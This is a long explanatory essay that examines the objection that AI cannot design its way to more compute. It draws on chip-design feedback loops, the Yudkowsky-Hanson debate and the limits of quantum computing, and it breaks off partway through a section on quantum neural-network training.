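# Can AI Bootstrap Its Own Compute? The Objection That Better Designs Still Depend on Existing Hardware

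## What does it mean to say that AI cannot design its way to more compute?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI. Many people who expect one also expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less.

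Such an acceleration could come through hardware. An AI good enough at engineering would design better chips, or perhaps a useful quantum computer. These would run a better AI, which would design still better machines. A common objection is that the AI has to do its designing on existing machines, and a finished design adds no computing power until someone builds it. *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025) excerpts a post in which Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, makes the general complaint that people who theorise about superintelligence treat hardware improvement as an abstract idea and overlook that "computation is physical".

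### What compute is for, and where it comes from

Compute is the computing power available for training, running and experimenting with AI systems. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and it takes about three months for a state-of-the-art system, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought. Every copy of the finished model occupies chips while it works, so the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that one frontier developer's present compute could already sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, provided that expert-level systems need no more compute to run than today's systems do. Researchers also use the same chips for experiments, because they have to test a new training method before they trust a large model to it.

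More chips help in two of these ways at once. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a developer whose total computing power doubles can run twice as many copies of its AI and also use twice as much computing power for training, which makes each copy more capable. If those copies then work on getting more chips, the process reinforces itself.

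Getting more chips involves both design and manufacturing. Engineers write, simulate and lay out a chip's circuits on computers to produce a complete description of them. They then send the finished design for manufacture, a step called tape-out. A fab, or chip factory, prints the circuits on silicon wafers layer by layer. Separate companies usually do these jobs. Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan runs the fabs that make them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that project the circuit patterns onto the wafers.

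The objection concerns a design-capable system, meaning an AI that can design better hardware than people can but cannot necessarily build it. Such a system could do all the design work of Nvidia's engineers, and Nvidia would still have to wait for TSMC to manufacture the chips.

The length of the wait depends on what the AI has designed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) separates AI that creates better chip designs for current manufacturing processes from AI that develops new tools and processes for making faster chips. Forethought notes that a fab that is already running can often start printing a new design without delay. An improvement to ASML's machines takes longer, because someone has to build the new machines and install them in fabs before they can print anything.

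### Good's argument

The idea of machines designing better machines goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good inferred that such a machine "could design even better machines", that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that people would never need to invent anything again. Ord spells out the chain that Good left implicit, in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its predecessor.

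Good's inference goes straight from designing better machines to an explosion, without a step in which the machines are built. He discussed construction only for the first ultraintelligent machine, and mentioned only design for its successors. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his remark that human survival depends on the "early construction" of such a machine, and his view that it was more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He also argued that it would probably have to be "ultraparallel", which suggests a great deal of hardware working at the same time.

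A charitable reader can take "design" to mean both designing and building. Forethought's restatement of the idea includes both, saying the explosion begins once AI systems can "design and build" more capable AI systems. Most of the dispute is about whether an AI that can design better systems can therefore also get them built, and how soon.

### The objection, premise by premise

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

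1. How well an AI system performs depends on compute: the compute that trained it, the compute it runs on, and the compute behind the experiments that led to it.
2. Much more compute requires new hardware, whether better chips or simply more of them.
3. A design is not hardware. It computes nothing until someone manufactures it.
4. So an AI has to work out each hardware improvement on machines that already exist, and someone has to build that improvement with factories that already exist.

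Almost everyone accepts that a design is not hardware, including people who take an intelligence explosion very seriously. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people at OpenAI and Anthropic, write that hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years. They give this as one of two reasons for concentrating on software, the other being that AI systems are getting better at AI research.

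AI performance depends both on the amount of compute and on how well the software uses it. Researchers use the term "effective compute" to count gains in the efficiency of algorithms as if they were extra computing power. An AI that finds a way to train an equally good model with half the calculation has doubled effective compute for training without adding a chip. The objection is about physical compute, so its strength depends on how much an AI can improve without more of it.

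The word "much" in the second premise also matters, because a developer can get some extra compute by renting chips from others or reassigning its own. Once the existing stock is fully in use, further growth in physical compute has to come from a fab.

In the conclusion, "already exist" means existing at the time of the step in question. The first improved chips, once built, count among the existing machines for the next design. On this reading, each generation of hardware depends on the previous one, and the conclusion does not, on its face, imply that any generation depends on itself.

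### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three loops through which AI could speed up its own progress, and the objection bears on them very unequally.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which yields better AI on the same chips. Forethought's central case is the full automation of research and engineering at a leading AI company. For a small example that has already happened, Ord cites the use of AI to design a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of the work in a neural network. Here the gap between design and construction all but closes. An improved algorithm is a finished product as soon as it works, and a developer can load it onto chips that it already owns. (Some software gains do have to wait for the next training run.)

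In the chip technology loop, AI improves chip designs and manufacturing processes, which yields more compute per chip. Forethought imagines AI automating all the cognitive research work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, with no increase in the number of factories. Chan and colleagues note that AI already aids chip design, citing AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind system that arranges the components of a chip. Forethought classes chip technology research as virtual work but adds that it requires physical hardware experiments. After the research, a fab still has to adopt the new technology and print the chips.

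In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by making more of them and building more chip factories. In Forethought's example, which is still hypothetical, robots mine and transport the raw materials, then build and run a fab, and its chips train AI systems that design better robots. Forethought expects this loop to close last because it requires physical skills from across the semiconductor supply chain, and robotics has been a relatively slow part of AI.

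Forethought estimates that the delays in these loops range from months for training a new model to years for building a fab. Software progress alone might produce an explosion. If it doesn't, software and chip technology together might, or AI might need to take over chip production as well. The claim that AI cannot design its way to more compute is not enough to rule out an explosion from software alone, because that scenario requires no new chips. A critic would also have to argue that software progress would soon stall on a fixed stock of chips.

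### The strong form and the weak form

Critics make two claims under the heading of this objection, and the difference between them is large.

In its strong form, the objection is that the loop cannot start because the AI needs hardware it has yet to design. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI*, a magazine piece about the forecasts of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a similar argument. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that produce more robot factories, and the critic asks what the robots would build them with. If other robots mine the resources, some factory had to make those robots, out of resources that robots had mined, so on this account the process could never start. But the critic draws a milder conclusion, that giant computing clusters and huge robot workforces would take far more than artificial general intelligence (AI that can do more or less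 any intellectual task a person can). One can accept that much else in the world would have to change without thinking that the change could never begin.

The strong form does not follow from the three premises alone. It also requires the premise that no AI running on today's machines could design better ones, which a critic would have to argue for separately.

The weak form of the claim is that the loop can start but runs no faster than people and machines can build hardware. Suppose that one turn of a hardware loop consists of a design time *d* followed by a build time *b*. Ord calls the total, *d* + *b*, the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop. A design-capable system can push *d* towards zero but by definition does not change *b*, so it can speed up the turns by at most a factor of (*d* + *b*)/*b*. If designing and building took equally long,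 an AI that designed chips instantly would only double the pace, and greater intelligence would not increase it further while *b* stayed the same.

This form limits AI progress as a whole only if, in addition to the three premises, most of that progress requires new hardware and AI does not shorten the build time. Someone can accept the limit on hardware and still expect a dangerous year of software improvements. A commenter in the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expects software alone to bring improvements of one to three orders of magnitude (tenfold to a thousandfold) before "slow expensive hardware changes" get in the way, and thinks the jump could take six to twelve months.

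If the strong form of the objection holds, an AI that can design better hardware cannot set off a hardware-driven takeoff, fast or slow. Human engineers and ordinary investment would continue to drive growth in compute, and a fast takeoff would have to come from software running on existing chips. If only the weak form holds, a hardware-driven takeoff is still possible but would take longer, probably too long to count as fast.

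That second outcome is only a limited refutation. 80,000 Hours sorts people's views on takeoff into two camps. The faster camp relies mainly on the algorithmic loop and expects an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months, with chips and robots taking over later. The slower camp relies on chips and robots from the start and expects a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years. A critic who establishes the weak form for hardware and shows that software alone is not enough has made a good case for the slower camp, which still expects an explosion. Even the faster camp expects the process to take months, and 80,000 Hours reports that few people now find an overnight takeoff plausible, because experiments and training runs take time.

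### Four replies

Proponents of an intelligence explosion answer the objection in four ways.

- Existing machines suffice for the next step, since an AI only has to design something somewhat better than what it runs on.
- Software can improve on fixed chips, so AI progress can accelerate while the hardware stays the same.
- Developers can use more of the existing stock, because they own far more compute than one copy of a new system needs (a hardware overhang) and can put the excess to work at once.
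- AI can speed up the factories, or eventually replace them with factories that robots build and run.

The point about existing machines addresses the strong form. Software, spare compute and faster factories matter mostly to the weak form, where people disagree about how much time each could save.

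## Is the dependence on existing hardware really circular?

Engineers design chips on computers, which run on chips that earlier engineers designed on earlier computers. The chain goes back to machines that people designed with pencil and paper. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding observes that tools in general improve this way. People use the tools they have to build new ones, then add those to the set.

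In its strong form, the objection is that an AI needs better hardware to design better hardware. This sounds circular because "better hardware" refers to two different machines. Numbering the generations removes the circularity, since designing generation 3 may well require generation 2, but designing generation 2 requires only generation 1, which is already in a data centre. The Nautilus puzzle about robots that depend on other robots for their raw materials has a similar answer, because people can mine the metal for the first robots.

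Some critics argue that the dependence is circular because an AI needs more chips to become smarter, and it can't get them using intelligence it doesn't have yet. This is true of the first step, but the AI can use the abilities it already has, and anything it gains helps with the next step. So the argument shows at most that the first gains would come slowly, which is a version of the weak form.

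### What would make the strong form true

The strong form of the objection would be correct if no AI system running on existing hardware could design an improvement that existing factories could build.

The word "any" makes this condition hard for the critic to meet. If an AI running on today's chips can design a chip that is 5% faster, and a fab can make it, the loop has started, even though doubling the speed would take about fifteen such steps. The AI also doesn't have to find the best possible design. Nobody has an efficient method for arranging a large chip's components perfectly, and engineers have never needed one, because an arrangement better than last year's is good enough.

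The condition would be met if chips had no buildable improvements left, but this seems false for now, since chip companies keep releasing faster chips. It would also be met if people could find the improvements but an AI running on the same computers could not. A critic might argue, for example, that human-level engineering takes more computing power than anyone owns. That would be a serious argument, but it is an empirical claim about how much compute intelligence requires and involves no circularity. Chan and colleagues' estimate of millions of AI researchers is evidence against it, provided that expert-level systems need no more compute than today's.

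A critic who grants that an AI can design better chips contradicts that concession by adding that the AI would first need those chips. If such an AI is running, it is running on hardware that already exists.

Evidence from current practice is partial but points against the strong form of the objection. *CHIA* (2026) describes previous applications of AI to hardware design as interesting but early and isolated results. It introduces an open-source framework that passes a design repeatedly through chip design tools, simulators, AI models and coding agents, all running on present-day machines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weak improvement loops that still involve people are arguably already at work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that fragments of the self-improvement loop are now engineering practice, with agents that delegate work to other agents but do not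 yet design and train their own successors. People remain involved in all of this, so it falls short of a design-capable system. Still, existing machines are helping to design later ones, though it is unclear how much of the engineers' work they can take over.

### The Intel thought experiment

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who argued that a fast takeoff was likely, debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. One of Yudkowsky's posts, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, discussed the claim that Moore's law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Moore's law is the long-running trend for the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) on a chip to double every eighteen months or so. Yudkowsky attributed the claim to a commenter, Tim Tyler, who replied that he hadn't used those words but would happily defend the idea that improvements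 in each generation speed up progress towards the next.

To test whether Moore's law depends heavily on the engineers' computers, Yudkowsky imagined two changes at Intel, which designs and manufactures chips. In one, its engineers had to use computers from 1998. In the other, they received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so they could use them but not learn how they worked. If the dependence were strong, the old computers should slow Moore's law drastically and the new ones should speed it up greatly. Yudkowsky guessed that neither would make much difference, and that a doubling might take nineteen months with the old computers and seventeen with the new ones. He thought Intel probably spent little on computing compared with salaries and fabs, so computing power was unlikely to be what limited its engineers. He added that he didn't work at Intel and was open to correction.

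He guessed that a doubling would take seventeen months with 2018 computers and nineteen with 1998 computers, but the nineteen-month doubling would be much harder to achieve. At one doubling every eighteen months, computers become about a hundred times faster in ten years. Suppose that Intel spent one of its eighteen months on computation. The 2018 machines would cut that month to about seven hours, so a doubling would take seventeen months, as he guessed. On the 1998 machines, the same computation would take a hundred months. To finish in nineteen months, Intel would have to do it in two. It would need about fifty times as many of the old machines and software that could divide the work among them without losing efficiency, or its engineers would have to simulate less.

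Commenters on Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* raised much the same point. One argued that engineers have to simulate a chip design before manufacture to catch logic errors, and that nobody could have simulated Intel's Tera-scale research chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would use clusters of old chips, spend more on computing and lose little time. He conceded that old machines might be a problem for simulating the physics of possible new chip technologies.

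Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, replied that simulated physics was central to chip design. The slowest signal paths on a chip limit its speed, and engineers find those paths with physically realistic simulations. Better simulations let them design closer to the limit, and the available computing power usually determines how good the simulations are. Another commenter had suggested that Intel could get a faster chip by printing an old design with smaller circuits. Harris pointed out that the slowest paths change in partly unpredictable ways when a chip shrinks, so this also depends on simulation. He added that Intel could not generally replace faster processors with a larger number of slower ones, because software that runs efficiently on many processors was hard to write and even harder to change. Yudkowsky said he'd had no idea that chip engineers relied so heavily on physics simulations.

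When Yudkowsky asked for a rough number, Harris guessed that chip design time would scale closely with computing power, so that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. Much of the work on the manufacturing process consists of physical experiments, and he conservatively assumed that extra computing power would not speed up that work at all. But the manufacturing process also limits the number of transistors on a chip. Harris's estimate therefore contradicts Yudkowsky's view of design work but leaves his estimate for Moore's law, strictly defined, roughly unchanged. Both numbers are guesses, and Harris said that he had never been a process designer.

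Yudkowsky then asked whether Moore's law should slow down, since individual processors had stopped getting faster. Harris thought Intel could probably keep gaining speed for perhaps another ten years by putting more processors on each chip, because programmers had become better at dividing up computations. That makes it more plausible that a company could substitute many slow machines for a few fast ones, although programs written for many processors remain harder to change.

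The exchange concerns how much slower Intel would be, and it gives the strong form very little support. Even the commenter who called the simulation impossible was talking about a leap of ten years. Intel designed the Tera-scale chip on the computers of its own time. A slow machine can also model a faster one if the engineers are willing to wait and it has enough memory, and the same commenter mentioned that Intel tries out future processors on programmable chips, whose logic engineers can rewire. Nor do engineers have to simulate everything. As another commenter on *Sustained Strong Recursion* explained, testing every possible 128-bit input would take 2<sup>128</sup> tests, which no computer could finish, so engineers concentrate on analysing the logic. (Quantum computers may be a harder case, because the cost of simulating one exactly can grow exponentially with its size.)

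Tyler also objected that the thought experiment changes only the computers at Intel. Intel's chips also help people who write the design software Intel uses, make its other equipment, or put useful information online, and the experiment leaves all of that in place. This seems right, and it means the experiment understates how much chip progress depends on earlier chips. It also means that much of the feedback reaches Intel indirectly, through other companies.

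### When each generation costs more to design

Harris mentioned that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex and much faster. This fits an argument from some sceptics of fast takeoff, who accept that the loop is already running, since each generation of computers helps to design the next. But they argue that each generation takes about twice as much computation to design as the one before, so engineers use up the extra speed keeping to the same schedule, and the result is steady exponential growth.

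Suppose that computers become *s* times faster with each generation, and that each generation takes *c* times as much computation to design as the one before. Design time is the amount of computation divided by the speed, so it changes by a factor of *c*/*s* each generation. If *c* and *s* are both 2, the design time stays the same. The table shows what happens when the first design takes twelve months of pure computation and computers double in speed each generation.

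| Growth in design work per generation (*c*) | First design | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the middle row, machines are a thousand times faster after ten generations, although the loop itself does not speed up. In the bottom row, each generation takes longer than the last, but an existing machine still designs each new one. A large amount of design work can therefore make the loop slow, perhaps too slow to be interesting, without making it circular.

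Sceptics who make this argument think design work would double each time because steady gains usually take exponentially growing effort. One of their examples is chess programs, which gain roughly the same number of rating points from each doubling of computing power. Yudkowsky suggested another possible explanation for the regular pace of Moore's law. If customers care about proportional improvements in computing power, Intel might spend whatever it takes to achieve a certain multiple and no more. The regular schedule would then partly reflect a business decision, and would be weak evidence of how fast a company could go if it had a reason to hurry.

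The effort needed to improve designs could also rise so steeply that reinvestment achieves almost nothing. Yudkowsky (2013) describes this view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, though he does not share it. The argument is that on most interesting problems, a linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets back only log(*w*). If it adds that gain to its original effort and tries again, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)). With *w* = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the result rises only from 6.908 to 6.915, and further rounds would add even less.

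Yudkowsky uses a number from nuclear physics to distinguish a loop that dies out from one that grows. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The first human-made reaction to pass 1, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It grew slowly because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late. If prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he does not mean this as an argument by analogy, but the example shows that whether a process sustains itself is a separate question from how long each round takes. Critics who point to the wait for new hardware have mostly given evidence about the length of a round.

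*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a more recent model that applies a similar distinction directly to AI research. Its "gain" is the amount by which stronger AI raises the productivity of later research, and its "frontier hardness" is the rate at which direct improvements become less productive as capability advances. The model also includes the delay between an improvement and the resulting increase in productivity. In the chip example, the growth in speed roughly corresponds to the gain and the growth in design work to the hardness. The delay covers both designing and building the chip.

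### When people are no longer the slow step

In a 2010 piece that Vinding quotes at length, the software engineer Ramez Naam uses Intel to argue that self-improving intelligences already exist and have not set off an intelligence explosion. He counts large groups of people working with computers as superhuman intelligences because they can do things that no individual could. Intel puts its faster chips into the computers its teams use for design, and those computers then run better simulations and do more of the work. Yet Intel's growth, like that of most large technology companies, slowed in percentage terms as it got bigger. Naam concludes that positive feedback usually meets negative feedback, which slows growth.

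A company's growth rate is a poor measure of progress in chips, since sales can slow while the chips keep improving. But decades of improvement without an explosion need an explanation, and chips are not the only example. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson describes sets of tools that people use to improve other tools in the same set. These sets can improve especially quickly when the cycles are short and each tool greatly improves the next. He thinks that such bursts usually run out fast, and that no more than three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

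Hanson's main example is Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help it build better tools. The team invented the mouse and developed a working hypertext system. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools do not seem to have made his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson argues that this is because most tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips" and that his inventions had not made him a fast enough engineer to produce the next round of inventions (Hanson and Yudkowsky).

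The same answer applies to Intel. People were doing the thinking in all of these cases, and their tools did not make their brains any faster. Yudkowsky points out that throughout history, people benefited from agriculture, science and computers but could not use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use such gains to make its own mind larger or faster.

Suppose a chip takes twelve months to design. Engineers spend eleven months thinking, and computers spend one month running simulations. With each generation, the simulation work and the speed of the computers both double, so the simulations still take a month. Faster computers don't shorten the engineers' eleven months, so the design time stays at twelve months.

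Now replace the engineers with an AI that starts out thinking at the same speed but runs on the chips it helps to design. If each design takes the same amount of thinking as the last, the eleven months fall to five and a half with the next generation and then to less than three. The total design time goes from 12 months to 6.5, then 3.75, then about 2.4, and gets closer and closer to the one month of simulation. If the amount of thinking also doubles with each generation, the design time stays at twelve months, just as it did with people. So replacing the engineers doesn't guarantee acceleration. It removes a step whose speed was fixed, and whether progress then accelerates depends on whether design work grows more slowly than computing speed. (Yudkowsky wrote an equation for the extreme case, in which the researchers run entirely on their own chips and growth keeps accelerating.)

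Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had never defined the difference between a "tremendous" effect of computing power on progress and a "fractional" one. The example gives a way to measure that difference. Doubling the speed of the computers cuts the time needed for a given chip design by about 4% (two weeks out of twelve months) when people do the thinking, but by half when the AI does.

Partial automation would speed up the work much less. If people still did a tenth of the original thinking and AI did the rest instantly, their share would take 1.1 months. With the month of simulation, a design would take 2.1 months, so the work would go less than six times faster. As the AI's designs become more elaborate, people may need more time to check them.

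Vinding doubts that human engineers are the main bottleneck. He argues that even a million times as many agents working on software would soon run into other limits, such as hardware production and energy. *From AGI to ASI* likewise holds that physical work such as making better AI chips cannot speed up without limit and will dampen self-improvement. Both claims are plausible, and nothing in the example above shortens the time it takes to build a chip.

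Harris considered what Intel might do if design became hundreds of times faster while the manufacturing process stayed the same. He thought it would make little economic sense to redesign much the same chip hundreds of times as often. Because Intel could try out designs so quickly, he expected it to attempt much more radical ones instead, such as chips without a central clock, or chips with far more of their circuitry active at once (at the time, only about a tenth of the devices on a chip changed state on any clock tick). An AI system that could design chips but had to rely on existing fabs would be in a similar position. It could not make the transistors smaller, so it would have to find better ways to use them.

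## Does the objection hold for quantum computers?

Engineers can simulate a faster chip on a slower one if they are willing to wait, but simulating a quantum computer on ordinary chips can take impractically long. If an AI running on ordinary chips cannot simulate a large quantum computer, it may seem unable to design one without already having a quantum computer. This is probably the most plausible version of the objection's strong form.

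In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom connected superintelligence with the growth in computing power that quantum technology might bring, according to *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence* (Grabowska and Gunia, 2024). Grabowska and Gunia are sceptical of the idea. Quantum computers could drive a hardware loop only if an AI on ordinary machines could design them and they sped up the work that AI systems do.

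### Why simulation is so expensive

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, has an amplitude for 0 and an amplitude for 1. Each amplitude is a complex number whose squared magnitude gives the probability of measuring that result. Two qubits have four amplitudes, one for each possible result (00, 01, 10 and 11). Each further qubit doubles the number, so *n* qubits have 2<sup>*n*</sup> amplitudes. We generally can't avoid this growth by describing each qubit separately, because qubits can be entangled, which means that their joint state can't be broken down into a state for each qubit.

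The most direct way to simulate a quantum computer is to store all its amplitudes and update them after each operation. At 16 bytes per amplitude (eight each for the real and imaginary parts), the memory required grows as follows.

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 17 GB |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 TB |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 18 PB |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bytes |

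A good laptop can simulate 30 qubits by storing their full quantum state, but 50 would strain the largest supercomputers because each added qubit doubles the memory required. IBM and Google already have devices with over 100 qubits, according to *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025), the transcript of a conference keynote. So a classical AI (one running on ordinary chips) cannot simulate even some existing quantum computers this way, let alone the much larger ones it might design.

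But the 2<sup>*n*</sup> figure applies to one method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson stresses in *Better late than never* that a classical computer can calculate everything a quantum computer can, though it might need exponentially more time, and that nobody has proved it does. Most experts expect that some quantum computations will remain impractical for classical computers. The best evidence is that people have searched for about fifty years for an efficient classical way to factor large numbers without finding one.

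Particular computations can still be much easier than they look. In June 2023, IBM researchers reported a quantum simulation of an array of tiny flipping magnets and claimed that no classical computer could feasibly do the same. Simons Foundation's *The Surprising Reason a Classical Computer Beat a Quantum Computer* (2024) describes how Joseph Tindall, who had been developing better classical algorithms for such problems, solved this one within two weeks using very little computing power. The number of qubits therefore indicates how much computing power the crudest simulation needs, and a designer may be able to manage with far less.

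### Designing a machine that nobody can simulate

People have already used ordinary computers to design quantum computers that they could not fully simulate. This alone makes the strong form of the objection hard to defend, because it holds only if an AI needs a full simulation for a job that human engineers do without one.

Engineers design quantum computers partly by working on small pieces. A quantum program consists mostly of operations on one or two qubits at a time, so they can model a pair of qubits and the link between them with a handful of amplitudes. Real circuits have extra energy levels, and neighbouring qubits disturb each other, but even a patch of ten qubits has only 1,024 amplitudes.

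Ordinary computers can also simulate some large quantum circuits efficiently. Clifford gates, a family of operations, can entangle thousands of qubits, yet an ordinary computer can track the resulting state without storing its amplitudes. It stores *n* properties that the state satisfies, each of which takes about 2*n* bits. For 1,000 qubits, that is about two million bits, or 250 kilobytes. Clifford gates on their own give no exponential advantage over classical computers, but they make up most of the operations in error correction, where much of the design effort goes.

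Quantum computers need error correction because qubits are unreliable. On the best superconducting devices, an operation on two qubits fails about once in a thousand tries. Today's machines can run computations with thousands of these operations, but by the keynote's estimate, a wide range of applications would need billions or trillions. An error-correcting code spreads one dependable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures groups of qubits for signs of errors, and a program called a decoder works out which errors probably occurred. To test a code, designers can add random errors to a simulated circuit and count how often the decoder gets them wrong.

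Theory can answer many of the questions about quantum computers that simulation cannot. The keynote recounts that by late 1996 researchers had established that a noisy quantum computer could efficiently imitate a perfect one if the noise was neither too strong nor too strongly correlated. This was long before anyone could build or simulate a machine of useful size.

Engineers then measure real devices to check whether the noise behaves as the theory assumes. If each step up in the size of a code halves the error rate, ten more steps should reduce it about a thousandfold. Engineers can predict this without simulating the larger machine, but the prediction would fail if larger machines had kinds of noise that smaller ones didn't show.

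Checking the finished machine doesn't always require a simulation either. If a quantum computer factors a large number, anyone can multiply the factors to check the answer. Current quantum computers are too small to factor numbers that classical computers can't, so researchers have looked for other tests. The company BlueQubit used a Quantinuum processor to run circuits that produce one output unusually often. The circuit's designer knows which output that is, but the researchers argue that a classical computer would struggle to find it from the circuit alone. Google's team has proposed comparing the results of two quantum computers, so that an existing machine could help check its successor.

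### What AI already contributes

AI is already taking on parts of this work. *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (Spiropulu and Neven, 2026) describes AlphaQubit, a decoder from Google DeepMind and Google's quantum team that uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. The developers trained it on plentiful synthetic data from simulated circuits with added errors, then fine-tuned it on measurements from real hardware. It had a lower error rate than the best human-designed decoders. A classical AI therefore improved the operation of a quantum computer without a full simulation of the machine, by combining feasible simulations with data from an existing device.

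AI also helps to inspect wafers for defects during manufacture and to calibrate new processors by searching many control settings for the ones that work best. Its role in chip design is more tentative. Google's team is using measurements from its chips to teach AI how design choices affect performance, and hopes eventually to automate the design. Spiropulu and Neven present this as a goal, and Neven leads the Google laboratory that does the work, so their account is weak evidence that AI can design these chips.

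Better algorithms can reduce the hardware that a designer needs. In 2025 Craig Gidney estimated that fewer than a million physical qubits would be enough to break a widely used form of encryption, down from the 20 million that he and Martin Ekerå had estimated earlier. *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* attributes the saving to approximate arithmetic, denser storage of idle qubits and more efficient versions of some demanding operations, in exchange for a running time a few times longer. Humans found this improvement without a million-qubit machine, and an AI could look for similar ones on ordinary chips.

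A better argument for the critic is that some problems may appear only in large machines, and neither theory nor small prototypes would reveal them. An AI would then have to design a somewhat larger machine, wait for someone to build it, measure it and try again. That could be slow, but it supports only the weak form of the objection, since the AI could design each prototype with the machines it already had.

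### How much compute would a quantum computer add?

Suppose the AI succeeds and someone builds a large, reliable quantum computer. Popular accounts often suggest that a machine with *n* qubits would try 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities at once, which would make it a very powerful source of compute.

A quantum computer can update 2<sup>*n*</sup> amplitudes in one operation, but measuring *n* qubits gives only *n* bits. Grabowska and Gunia cite a theorem, published by Alexander Holevo in 1973, that nobody can extract more than one bit of information from each qubit. Measuring an equal mixture of all the possibilities would return one of them at random. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, and people know how to do this only for certain problems.

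Factoring is the best-known example of a quantum speedup. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a classical supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer. But training a language model does not involve factoring large numbers. In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Chad Orzel (2025) argues that most computations don't have the right structure for a quantum speedup. A quantum computer could still run them, but it would go through the same steps as an ordinary computer and take far longer on each one.

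Search is a more relevant example, because many problems in AI and engineering involve looking for a good option among a huge number. Suppose exactly one of *N* items passes a test, and nothing about the items indicates which one. An ordinary computer may have to test all *N*, while Grover's algorithm needs about (π/4)√*N* quantum steps. For a trillion items, that is about 800,000 steps.

The algorithm begins by giving every item the same amplitude, which for a trillion items is one millionth. Each step raises the amplitude of the right item, at first by about two millionths, and lowers the others slightly. The probability of measuring an item is the square of its amplitude, so the chance of getting the right item grows much faster than it would if the computer tested items one by one. After about 785,000 steps, a measurement will almost certainly give the right item.

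This looks like a speedup of more than a million, but it measures steps rather than time. An ordinary processor completes a basic step in under a nanosecond. The keynote gives about a microsecond for one round of error-checking measurements on some solid-state quantum devices, and about a millisecond (a million nanoseconds) on neutral-atom machines. A full operation on logical qubits can take many rounds. If each quantum step takes a million times as long as a classical one, a single processor of each kind compares as follows.

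| Items to search | Classical steps (at most) | Quantum steps | Quantum time compared with classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | 785 | 785 times longer |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> | 785,000 | about the same |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> | 785 million | about 1,270 times shorter |

The advantage does return for very large searches. An ordinary processor that tests one item per nanosecond would need about 32 years to search 10<sup>18</sup> items, while the quantum computer would need about nine days. But an AI developer has far more than one processor, and a million of them could share the search and finish in about 17 minutes. Grover's algorithm gains much less from sharing, since a million quantum computers would finish only a thousand times sooner than one.

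Faster quantum hardware would change these numbers, because a quantum computer that doubles in speed can search four times as many items in the same time. The computer must also be able to run the test efficiently on many possibilities at once. If the items are stored records, loading a trillion of them takes about a trillion steps, which cancels the speedup before the search begins.

### Could it train a neural network?

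A quadratic speedup like Grover's is therefore unlikely to transform AI soon. An exponential speedup in training could have a much larger effect, and Spiropulu and Neven describe a proposed algorithm that might provide one for certain neural networks.

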